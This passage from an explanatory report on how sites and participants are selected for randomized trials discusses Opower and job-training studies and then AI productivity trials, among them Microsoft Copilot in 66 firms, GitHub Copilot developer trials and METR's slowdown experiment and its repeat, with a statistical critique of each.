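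Allcott traces the bias to several causes. Utilities often began with their heaviest users, who had more electricity to save, and added other customers later. On average, each new group a utility added saved 0.09 points less than the group before. Utilities in wealthier areas with more environmentalists also signed up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to mail from the company.

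Little of the selection between utilities was deliberate. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten, starting with people they knew, and neither the founders nor the utilities had much idea where the letters would work best. People turned out to be readiest to save energy in the places most interested in saving it.

The measured traits of utilities explained just under a third of the decline in effects from earlier to later sites. An analyst with all 111 results might therefore still mispredict the effect of a national program. Those utilities' customers were wealthier and more environmentalist than the rest of the country, and Allcott's estimate of national savings fell from $1.80 billion to $1.45 billion after he adjusted for these differences.

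The bias appeared even before Opower's trials, when researchers tested the idea by hanging comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb. The effects were three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites. Delivery by hand may account for some of the difference, but a forecast of national savings based on that suburb would have been far too high.

Random sampling would have greatly reduced the error. Effects had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across sites, so ten sites drawn at random from the 111 would typically have missed the overall average by about 0.14 points. Replacing the trials with cheaper, non-randomized studies of a broader set of utilities would not have helped. When Allcott estimated the savings at the first ten sites without using the control groups, the results were so far off that trials elsewhere predicted a site's effect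 better than a non-randomized study at the site itself.

### The sites that refuse

Opower's later trials revealed the bias in its earlier ones. Most programs are never tested in a hundred more trials, so evaluators can see which sites refused to take part but not what effect the program would have had there.

The best-known case is the trial of job training under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the main federal training program of its time. The evaluators had hoped to choose sites at random within groups defined by size, region and program quality. They approached about 200 sites, but only 16 agreed to take part. *Review of Recent Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003), published by the US Department of Labor, records that the trial began at those 16 sites in November 1987.

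A refusal rate of 92 percent is alarming, but we can't tell from it which way the results were biased, if at all. Sites may have joined because their managers were confident of good results, or because they had enough applicants to spare some for a control group. The economist James Heckman, a prominent critic of the trial, called the evidence on whether its results applied elsewhere "indirect" and "hardly decisive." The 16 sites that joined averaged about 270 people each, too few to show whether effects differed even among those sites. The Department of Labor planned to choose local programs at random when it evaluated JTPA's successor.

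In medicine, the selection is often intentional. Two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear a blocked neck artery admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the procedure and low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients at those hospitals, drugs might have been the better choice. The trials had correctly measured the results skilled surgeons could get, but many of the new patients went to other surgeons.

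Early sites can also understate a program's effect. Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016) found this in education, in *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*. They combined lists of the school districts that had joined 11 earlier studies with nationwide student outcomes from Reading First, a federal program for teaching young children to read. A study of Reading First in those districts would, on average, have understated its effect by 0.10 standard deviations. Many of the average test-score effects in the 15-trial reanalysis were no larger than that, so a bias that size could make a useful program look ineffective.

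Allcott suggests that such a bias might arise because organizations willing to test a new program may already run several good ones, which leaves the new program less to add. That could be true of the districts in the 11 studies, though Bell and colleagues examined only one program, and the same districts might overstate the effect of another. An evaluator who knows why sites joined can make a reasonable guess about the direction of the bias, but should not be too confident in it, because even Opower's household data from ten sites and half a million homes suggested the wrong direction.

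## AI assistants inside firms: the 66-firm Copilot trial and three developer trials

In 2023 and 2024, 66 large companies gave an AI assistant to a random half of the office workers they had signed up for a trial. Each company randomized its own workers, so this is the closest AI counterpart to a multi-site social experiment, with slightly more sites than the 59 welfare offices. How often people used the assistant depended heavily on which company they worked for. On average, it reduced time spent on email but not in meetings. In separate trials at three companies, developers who used a coding assistant finished about a quarter more tasks, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect differed between companies.

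### How the firms came to take part

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers for up to six months. The treatment was a license for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an LLM to Microsoft's email, meeting and writing programs. It can summarize a chain of emails, draft a reply, or tell someone who joins a meeting late what they missed. Workers with a license chose how much to use it. The control group did not get Copilot but could still use ChatGPT and similar tools, so the trial measured the value of adding Copilot to the tools workers already had.

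The data came from Microsoft's software, which logged how long people spent on email, in meetings and on documents. The researchers never saw what anyone wrote, so they could not measure the quality of the work. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, though they had full discretion over the results they published.

Each firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licenses at the time. Microsoft's marketing team looked for firms willing to assign at least 50 of them by lottery, and each firm had to find at least two candidates for every license in the lottery. Two more firms agreed to take part but never randomized. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, a companion report by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), says that Microsoft invited only very large firms, most of them multinationals.

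These firms chose to buy a new tool early and to join a study of it, so they were probably keener than most, as Opower's first utilities turned out to be. The firms also decided which workers entered the lottery, and most held back their highest-priority staff because anyone in the trial had only a 50 percent chance of getting a license. If managers judged correctly who needed Copilot most, the trial left out some of the people who would have gained most from it. The choice of firms may therefore have inflated the average effect while the choice of workers reduced it, and the trial cannot show which influence was stronger.

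### Why the employer mattered

More than 90 percent of workers with a license tried Copilot at least once, but many did not use it regularly. The average worker used it in 41 percent of the weeks, and firm averages ranged from 6.3 percent to 75 percent.

Chance explains little of that gap. Individual workers' use had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so the average for a firm with only 34 licensed workers would have a standard error of about 5 points. Most of the spread between firms reflects real differences in use, whereas the raw estimates for the welfare offices were mostly noise.

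Dillon and colleagues tested how well different kinds of information predicted a worker's use.

| Information used to predict use | Share of the variation between workers it explains |
|---|---|
| Industry | 4.5% |
| Industry and the month the firm started | 11.5% |
| Worker's habits before the trial, such as time in meetings | 11.8% |
| Firm | 25.6% |
| Firm, worker's habits and coworkers' access | 29.5% |

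A worker's employer explained 25.6 percent of the variation, more than twice as much as how that person had worked before. With this many firms and workers, randomly assigned firm labels would explain only about 2 percent. The 25.6 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between firms.

It is less clear what the firms did differently. Some trained their staff, and managers may have encouraged or discouraged use, but the researchers could not measure either. Some firms also recruited participants from a single department and others from across the company, so part of the "firm" effect may come from differences in participants' jobs.

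At firms where few workers used Copilot, those who did were especially likely to use it for email. Use in meetings was more common at firms where many workers used Copilot. Help with meetings may be more valuable when several colleagues have adopted it. If so, use by some workers could lead to more use within the same firm.

Such differences in use are differences in treatment contrast, so they should produce differences in effects. Assignment to Copilot cut email time by an average of 1.3 hours a week. If a week of use saved the same amount of time everywhere, then

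saving at a firm = 1.3 hours × (share of weeks used at that firm / 41%)

The saving would be about 12 minutes a week at the firm with the lowest use and 2.4 hours at the firm with the highest. The cross-site standard deviation, τ, would be about half an hour, or a little over a third of the average effect. For the welfare offices, τ was about nine tenths of the average effect.

This projection is rough. The true differences would be larger if workers at high-use firms used Copilot more because it suited their work better, and smaller if the few users at low-use firms were the people who gained most.

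### Less email, but no fewer meetings

Before the trial, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. The intention-to-treat effect was an average saving of 1.3 hours, or about 11 percent. For regular users, who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31 percent.

The 3.6-hour figure is the 1.3 hours divided by the increase in regular use that the licenses caused, about 36 percentage points. This calculation attributes the entire saving to regular users, so the result is too high if people who used Copilot in a third of the weeks also saved time. A later version of the paper instead counts everyone who used Copilot in the second half of the trial, 80 percent of those with a license, and estimates a saving of two hours per user. The 1.3-hour estimate doesn't depend on who counts as a user, but it applies to another firm only if its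 staff would use Copilot about as much as the trial's participants did.

The result also depends on what counts as email time. In the companion report, which covers 56 of the firms, workers with a license cut their weekly email reading by only 12 minutes, from 2.8 hours. That measure counts only the time people spent reading individual messages. The later paper groups messages into sessions and counts the gaps between them as email time unless a gap lasts more than 15 minutes. Someone who opens a message, works on a spreadsheet for ten minutes and then opens another message has spent ten minutes more on email by the second measure than by the first. The true saving is probably between 12 minutes and 1.3 hours, since some of those gaps are real interruptions and others are ordinary work.

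Workers with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before and took no longer to reply, so they don't seem to have saved time by neglecting their email. They also spent about 18 fewer minutes a week on email outside their normal working hours.

Meetings were the most common use of Copilot, yet the time people spent in them hardly changed. The estimate is an increase of 5 minutes a week, which is precise enough to rule out a saving of more than about a minute. Regular users finished co-authored documents about 25 percent faster, but the number of documents people completed did not clearly change.

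Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed the parts of their work that they could change alone. Anyone can read a summary instead of a long email chain, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone's agreement, and the median worker had only one close colleague with a license. The researchers tested this by comparing workers with more and fewer licensed colleagues, and found no significant differences in the effects. But even in the group with more, an average of only 37 percent of close colleagues had licenses. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a whole firm gets the tool and reorganizes its work. Unlike with job-search programs, expanding access could increase the benefit.

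### How much the effects differed by firm

The paper reports how much use varied between firms but gives no estimate of τ for the effects. A rough upper limit follows from the standard error of the average email saving, which is 0.19 hours and already allows for differences between firms. If the 66 firms were of equal size, their separate estimates would have a standard deviation of about

0.19 × √66 ≈ 1.5 hours

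This includes chance error, so τ is probably below 1.5 hours. Copilot could still have saved no time on email at a good number of firms. A later revision reportedly used machine-learning methods to look for differences in effects and found few. That suggests τ is well below 1.5 hours, though a search across workers' characteristics could miss differences between employers.

In the companion report, Dillon and colleagues found that meeting time rose significantly at six firms, by an average of 26 minutes a week, and fell significantly at about as many, by an average of 25 minutes. With 56 firms, chance alone would produce about three significant results, so some of these differences are probably real. The averages exaggerate their size, though, because the researchers assigned firms to the two groups based on each firm's result, which depends partly on luck.

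Some of the increases may reflect meetings that workers moved to Microsoft Teams to get a summary from Copilot. Ten of the 66 firms mainly used another company's software for video meetings, so a switch to Teams would raise their logged meeting time even if nobody met for longer. The later paper leaves those firms out of its analysis of meetings.

The companion report also gives results for the four industries with the most firms. The table shows the effect of a license in minutes a week, with standard errors in brackets.

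| Industry | Firms | Reading email | Time in Teams meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 9 | −11.0 (2.8) | +7.4 (3.8) |
| Professional services | 8 | −6.7 (3.2) | −7.9 (3.6) |
| Banking and finance | 7 | −12.6 (4.3) | +6.4 (4.0) |
| Construction and manufacturing | 6 | −9.9 (4.4) | −0.9 (3.3) |

People spent less time reading email in every industry, and chance could easily account for the differences between industries. Time in meetings rose in some industries and fell in others. The 15-minute gap between telecommunications and professional services would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but the report makes many. A firm outside the trial could reasonably expect a similar tool to save some time on email, but it could learn little about the effect on its own meetings from the trial's average.

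### Three companies and a coding assistant

Time on email is a poor measure of output. A better one at software companies is the number of pull requests, which are finished pieces of work that developers submit for colleagues to review. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) used this measure in three trials of GitHub Copilot, a different product that suggested code as developers typed. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, ran one trial on its own staff, mostly in the United States. The consulting company Accenture ran another in Southeast Asia, and the third took place at a large electronics manufacturer that the paper does not name.

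| Company | Developers analyzed | How the comparison ended | Effect of use on completed tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | Control group asked for access and got it early, in April 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 316 | Control group got access in December 2023, after five months | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | All teams got access within about six weeks | +54.0% | 42.6 |
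| Pooled | 4,867 | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

The pooled effect is statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 to 46 percent, but it depends mostly on Microsoft. Cui and colleagues weighted each estimate by its precision, which gives Microsoft 64 percent of the weight, Accenture 30 percent and the manufacturer 6 percent. The manufacturer supplied more than 60 percent of the developers, but the period when only some of its teams had access was too short to add much information.

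In Microsoft's trial, the gap in Copilot use between the treatment and control groups was at its widest for only a few weeks. The trial began in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and only 8.5 percent of the treatment group signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent. Shortly afterward, developers in the control group began asking for Copilot, partly because some of them worked on AI products, and the company gave them access.

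Cui and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to weeks when the two groups differed more in their use of Copilot. This makes good use of the data, but the result depends on the weights. Without them, the pooled effect is 18.7 percent with a standard error of 15.1, which is not statistically significant. In the simplest comparison, which covers only the months before the control groups got access, offering Copilot raised completed tasks by 4.7 percent at Microsoft and Accenture together, with a standard error of 3.6. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence that using Copilot helped developers finish more tasks, but weak evidence about how much.

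The three developer trials provide almost no evidence about how much the effect differs between companies. The published abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* notes that results vary across the experiments, and the estimates include 18 percent and 54 percent. But the standard errors are so large that, if the tool had exactly the same effect everywhere, three trials would still produce estimates at least this far apart nearly three times in four. The true effects could also differ a lot without the trials detecting it.

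The effect at a fourth company would be more uncertain than the standard error of 10.3 suggests, as it would be for a county copying Riverside. If true effects had a standard deviation of, say, 15 points across companies, the likely range for the next one would run from a loss of 10 percent to a gain of 62 percent. The 15 points is only an illustration, because three companies are too few to estimate the real figure.

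Accenture had started an earlier, fourth trial in April 2023, but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that month, including 42 percent of the participants. Among the 204 developers who remained, the estimated effect of using Copilot was a 39 percent drop in completed tasks, with a standard error of 37. Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main estimate because the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. That is a fair reason, but it was also the only trial with a negative estimate. Including it lowers the pooled effect to 21.3 percent, which is still statistically significant.

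The companies' tasks also differed in size. Before the trials, a Microsoft developer completed 0.86 pull requests a week and an Accenture developer 0.13, partly because Accenture's changes went into clients' live systems and needed more checks. A 27 percent increase at Microsoft is therefore roughly one extra pull request a month, while an 18 percent increase at Accenture is about one every ten months.

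The quality of the work may also have changed in different directions. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests from developers who used Copilot. At Accenture, developers who used it tried to compile their code, or turn it into a working program, almost twice as often, but a smaller share of those attempts succeeded. They may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then checking whether they worked. That isn't necessarily a bad way to program, but it means the extra attempts don't measure extra output.

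Cui and colleagues suggest several reasons why effects might differ. Accenture's developers probably used less common programming languages, which made up less of Copilot's training data. Accenture also trained its developers and told managers to encourage them to use the tool, while Microsoft only sent emails. People who adopt a tool to please a manager may gain less from it than people who adopt it because they expect it to help. If so, encouraging adoption could raise use while lowering the average gain per user.

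All these workplace effects are much smaller than the effect in an earlier laboratory experiment. There, Copilot cut the time developers needed for a single programming task by 58 percent, enough to complete more than twice as many such tasks in the same time. Real jobs include work that Copilot could not speed up, and the laboratory task may have suited the tool unusually well.

### Who gained in Kenya

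At Microsoft, developers with less time at the company completed 39 percent more tasks when they used Copilot, compared with 13 percent more for longer-serving colleagues, although the difference was not statistically significant. If AI always helped less experienced workers most, a firm could predict its gains from the makeup of its staff.

A trial in Kenya found a different pattern. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small business owners access to an AI adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on business performance. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial did about 15 percent better with it, and those that had been doing poorly did about 8 percent worse.

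Both groups asked for advice. Otis and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggested that the weaker performers did worse because they asked about harder problems. The review instead emphasizes how owners chose and implemented the adviser's suggestions. Either could explain why the Kenyan result differs from the coding trials. A developer can run suggested code and see at once whether it works, but a shopkeeper may not learn for months that a suggested discount was a mistake.

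If these two estimates are right, the result of such a trial depends heavily on who joins. A trial with four strong performers for every weak one would report

0.8 × 15% − 0.2 × 8% ≈ +10%

and a trial with the opposite mix would report a loss of about 3 percent. Both would be correct for their own participants. An analyst could adjust for the mix, but only by knowing in advance that past performance mattered, and the coding trials would have suggested the wrong direction.

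### What Danish pay records add

If AI tools save people time at work, this might eventually affect their pay or working hours. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for such effects in Denmark by linking surveys on chatbot use to official labor records. By the end of 2023, 41 percent of Danish workers in the occupations they studied had used ChatGPT for work. Dillon and colleagues report that the two economists found no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

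This is consistent with the workplace trials. A saving of 1.3 hours is about 3 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if workers turned all of it into extra output and employers passed half of the value on to them, pay would rise by about 1.6 percent. Some of the saved time probably goes to longer breaks or to tasks that don't earn extra pay. The Danish workers also weren't randomly assigned to use chatbots, so hidden differences between users and other workers could have concealed a small effect. The records are better evidence against large early changes in pay than against useful time savings.

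All of these studies tested early tools. The GitHub Copilot of 2022 and 2023 mostly completed the code a developer was already typing, while current agents can carry out whole programming tasks. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to what a firm would gain today. The differences in use between firms may have persisted, since they seem to have come from the firms as much as from the software, but people who gave up on Copilot could since have taken up better tools. *Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes how more than twenty companies, in industries including health care, finance and manufacturing, have experimented with generative AI and how their workers' roles changed. This evidence is more recent, but it does not come from a randomized trial, so it cannot supply a newer estimate of uplift.

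## METR's developer experiments: a slowdown, a repeat, and a vanishing control group

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Afterward, the programmers still believed AI had made them faster. METR began a repeat with newer tools in August 2025, and the new estimates pointed to a speedup. But by then many developers were avoiding work they might have to do without AI, so METR decided the new estimates were unreliable.

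### Sixteen developers and their own code

The company trials of coding assistants counted finished pull requests, which can increase without more work getting done, for instance if developers split a change into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by defining the tasks in advance. They recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on open-source projects. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

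Because the lottery assigned tasks rather than people, each developer was like a small site with its own treatment and control group, and differences in skill between developers could not bias the comparison. But with about 15 tasks per developer, the results for individuals were almost useless. One participant's individual estimate ranged from a 40 percent speedup to a 200 percent slowdown.

On tasks where the lottery allowed AI, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI at all. The researchers measured

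change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a positive number means a slowdown. The estimate was +19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw difference was even larger, at 34 percent, but the lottery had happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for that. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on the adjustment, as the gap between Kenya's two employers did, but both versions show a slowdown.

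The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. By that estimate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 48 minutes with it, but the actual time was about 71 minutes. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so developers never see the comparison that would correct their mistake about AI's effect on their speed. Some also found that work took less effort with AI, which is easy to confuse with taking less time.

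### Why these developers slowed down

Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of screen recordings. When they used AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

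The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers' overoptimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information about each project's unwritten rules. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years. The projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. An assistant could add less when the developer already knew the code well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks developers knew best. With so few developers, comparisons within the trial are weak evidence, but they suggest that a newcomer to the same code, or someone starting a small project, could have saved time with the same tools.

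Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of using it.

The trial also showed how an AI can do well on a benchmark and still slow down an expert. In preliminary work on some of the same projects, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution, but they usually left out documentation, important tests or the project's required formatting. A benchmark that only checks whether the code runs would pass this work, but a developer on a project with high standards has to add what is missing.

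One participant, who later described the trial, worked on the code of a discussion website and thought "open-source developer" suggested someone more eminent. In ordinary work, though less during the trial, the developer would look at social media while the AI was running and keep looking long after it had finished. The developer also spent time repeatedly correcting the same small style violations. The participant admitted holding back some tasks because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Large, open-ended projects, where AI might have saved more time, were also left out because they were hard to describe in advance.

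The participant found the slowdown plausible for early-2025 tools, but thought citing it three months after publication would be a mistake. Models had already improved noticeably between the participant's work in the study and its publication.

### The same developers, half a year later

For the repeat, METR recruited 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller, newer and less mature than those in the original trial. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

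| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers went from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size (−18 percent). *Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review of the evidence on AI programming, describes their result as essentially unchanged, apparently because it takes the minus sign to mean another slowdown. It is right that the estimate for new developers was much weaker.

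Neither new estimate rules out zero. But if the earlier and later estimates for the returning developers are independent, chance alone would produce a change that large only about 2 percent of the time. Better tools are an obvious explanation, though the pay and the tasks had also changed, and six of the original 16 developers did not return. The gap between returning and new developers is well within the range of chance, so there is little reason to think the returning group really gained more.

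### How the control group vanished

This kind of trial needs people who will do some of their work without AI. At Microsoft, the control group had asked for the coding assistant and got it early. METR could still enforce its ban on AI for tasks in the trial, but it could not make developers join the trial or submit every task. METR (2026) describes several ways this damaged the results.

More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the original trial felt "torn" between helping the research and enjoying the tools. Those who refused probably had the highest opinion of AI, and perhaps had learned to get the most out of it. The trial therefore had a form of site selection bias, with developers missing instead of sites.

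Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber.

An invented example shows how this affects the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six are routine and take 60 minutes each without AI and 57 with it. The other four suit AI well and take 180 minutes each without it and 90 with it.

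| Tasks the developer submits | Average without AI | Average with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 108 minutes | 70 minutes | 35% |
| Six routine, one that suits AI | 77 minutes | 62 minutes | 20% |
| Six routine only | 60 minutes | 57 minutes | 5% |

Random assignment is fair in every row, and with enough such tasks each estimate would be correct for the work submitted. But if a developer withheld the four tasks on which AI saves the most, the measured saving would be 5 percent instead of the true 35 percent.

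METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR considers rising expectations of AI the main reason for the selection, but the lower pay probably contributed. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly gave up on the tasks that were taking longest, the measured average time without AI would be too short, and the results would again understate how much time AI saved.

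Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and does something else during the 50 minutes in which the agent works. AI saved no time if the developer counts the whole hour, but 83 percent if they count only the ten minutes. Developers told METR that they found it hard to report their time when they worked this way, and the error could go in either direction.

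Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, or produced work of different quality with AI than without it. If a task took as long as before but came with better tests, measuring only time would miss the improvement.

### Is the measured speedup a lower bound?

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. This assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up, which the original trial gives some reason to doubt. Developers in that trial misjudged AI's average effect by about 40 percentage points. In the invented example, the developer might badly overrate AI on difficult work, so that the four withheld tasks really take 200 minutes with it. AI would then slow the developer down by 6 percent over all ten tasks, but the six submitted tasks would still show a 5 percent saving, so the estimate would overstate AI's benefit.

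The data give some support to METR's assumption. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found an overall speedup of 6 percent, with 12 percent on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5 percent on the others. So developers may be poor judges of how much AI helps but still have some idea of where it helps most. The evidence is thin, because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after noticing that higher cutoffs gave larger differences, and set aside statistical uncertainty.

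TFD then made a rough guess at the effect of the missing data by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that they resembled the ones with the largest measured gains. That gave a speedup of about 20 percent. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a high number, but the true speedup could still be higher, because the people who refused to take part may have gained more than anyone who did.

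METR is more confident that AI speeds developers up than about the size of the effect. *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, while METR's February post calls the same data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown. That seems a fair reading. Part of the evidence for a speedup is what developers told METR, and the original trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be. But the measured change among returning developers also suggests a speedup, and most of the known problems with the data probably made it look smaller than it was.

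### Trials in which nobody gives up AI

METR listed six other ways to study the question. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay people enough to follow the rules. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks. But more people would refuse, because developers who dislike doing half their work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more. Such a trial would also be less precise, because it would compare different people rather than each person with themselves.

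METR can also study AI's effects without a control group, by asking people how much AI helps them, testing how well agents complete tasks alone, or examining records of what developers do with AI. Such records are plentiful, since by early 2026 Claude Code was writing roughly 4 percent of the changes on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. In METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper bound on the gains. However, transcripts don't show what people would have done without the agent.

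The remaining option was to give everyone the same task, so that nobody could withhold one. In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot that also removed the need to work without AI. It randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, and

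8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

Developers who would refuse to give up AI may well accept an older model, which makes this design much easier to recruit for. But the 1.8 measures the benefit of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6, not how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also comes from a single task, so it can't show how uplift varies between tasks.

### What people report in surveys

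Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and company founders. METR asked them about speed and value separately. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in one hour instead of ten. That is a tenfold gain in speed, but the gain in value is small if the display matters little and the researcher would never have made it by hand.

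The answers differed as METR expected. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The median retrospective estimate of the gain in value for March 2025 was 1.3 times, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

Working three times as fast means taking 67 percent less time, far more than the 4 and 18 percent in the repeat. Better models and the people and tasks missing from the trial could each explain part of the gap. But the respondents also recalled a gain for the period in which METR had measured a slowdown. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the respondents were different people and this question was about value, but they are a reason to discount the survey.

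METR also discounts these self-reported gains. Its own employees reported the smallest gains of the groups it compared, perhaps because they knew about the original trial. METR also examined seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could inspect public work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

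### What newer models do on their own

METR's tests of AI agents show much faster progress than its trials with people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons for public models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons had doubled every four months in METR's original tests, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially after METR added much longer tasks. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about how current tools affect the same developers.

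A longer time horizon does not translate directly into uplift, because people still have to choose the work, explain it and check it. The tests also favor tasks that are easy to score, and results were weaker on tasks that required more judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. METR still saw progress on this kind of work, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

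Evidence from inside AI companies shows a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time in real work with estimates based on benchmarks. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures partly by extrapolating from a different index of model ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

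METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. It compared Anthropic with its own past because there was no equivalent company working without AI to serve as a control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

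Both the Anthropic estimate and the 1.8 from the fixed-task pilot come mainly from work with a clear measure of success. The gain is probably smaller for research staff who spend most of their time deciding which experiments are worth running.

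## Whether gains from AI last

Most effects in the social experiments shrank with time, while METR's estimates for software developers moved from a slowdown to a probable speedup. These trends are hard to compare because a gain from an AI tool can fade in four ways. People may stop using the tool. They may keep using it but gain less each time. They may lose the gain when they lose access, and perhaps do worse than people who never had the tool. Or they may keep the gain but lose their lead over others who have since started using the tool.

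A trial's average result cannot tell these apart. Suppose workers use AI for 60 percent of their tasks and save 20 percent of the time on each, while the control group has no AI. Then

average saving = 60% × 20% = 12%

A year later, the measured saving is only 6 percent. Workers may be using AI for half as many tasks, or saving half as much time on each. Or nothing may have changed for them, and the control group may now be using AI for 30 percent of its own tasks. In that case, a manager who canceled the licenses because of the lower figure would be making a mistake.

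### Two fast months with Cursor

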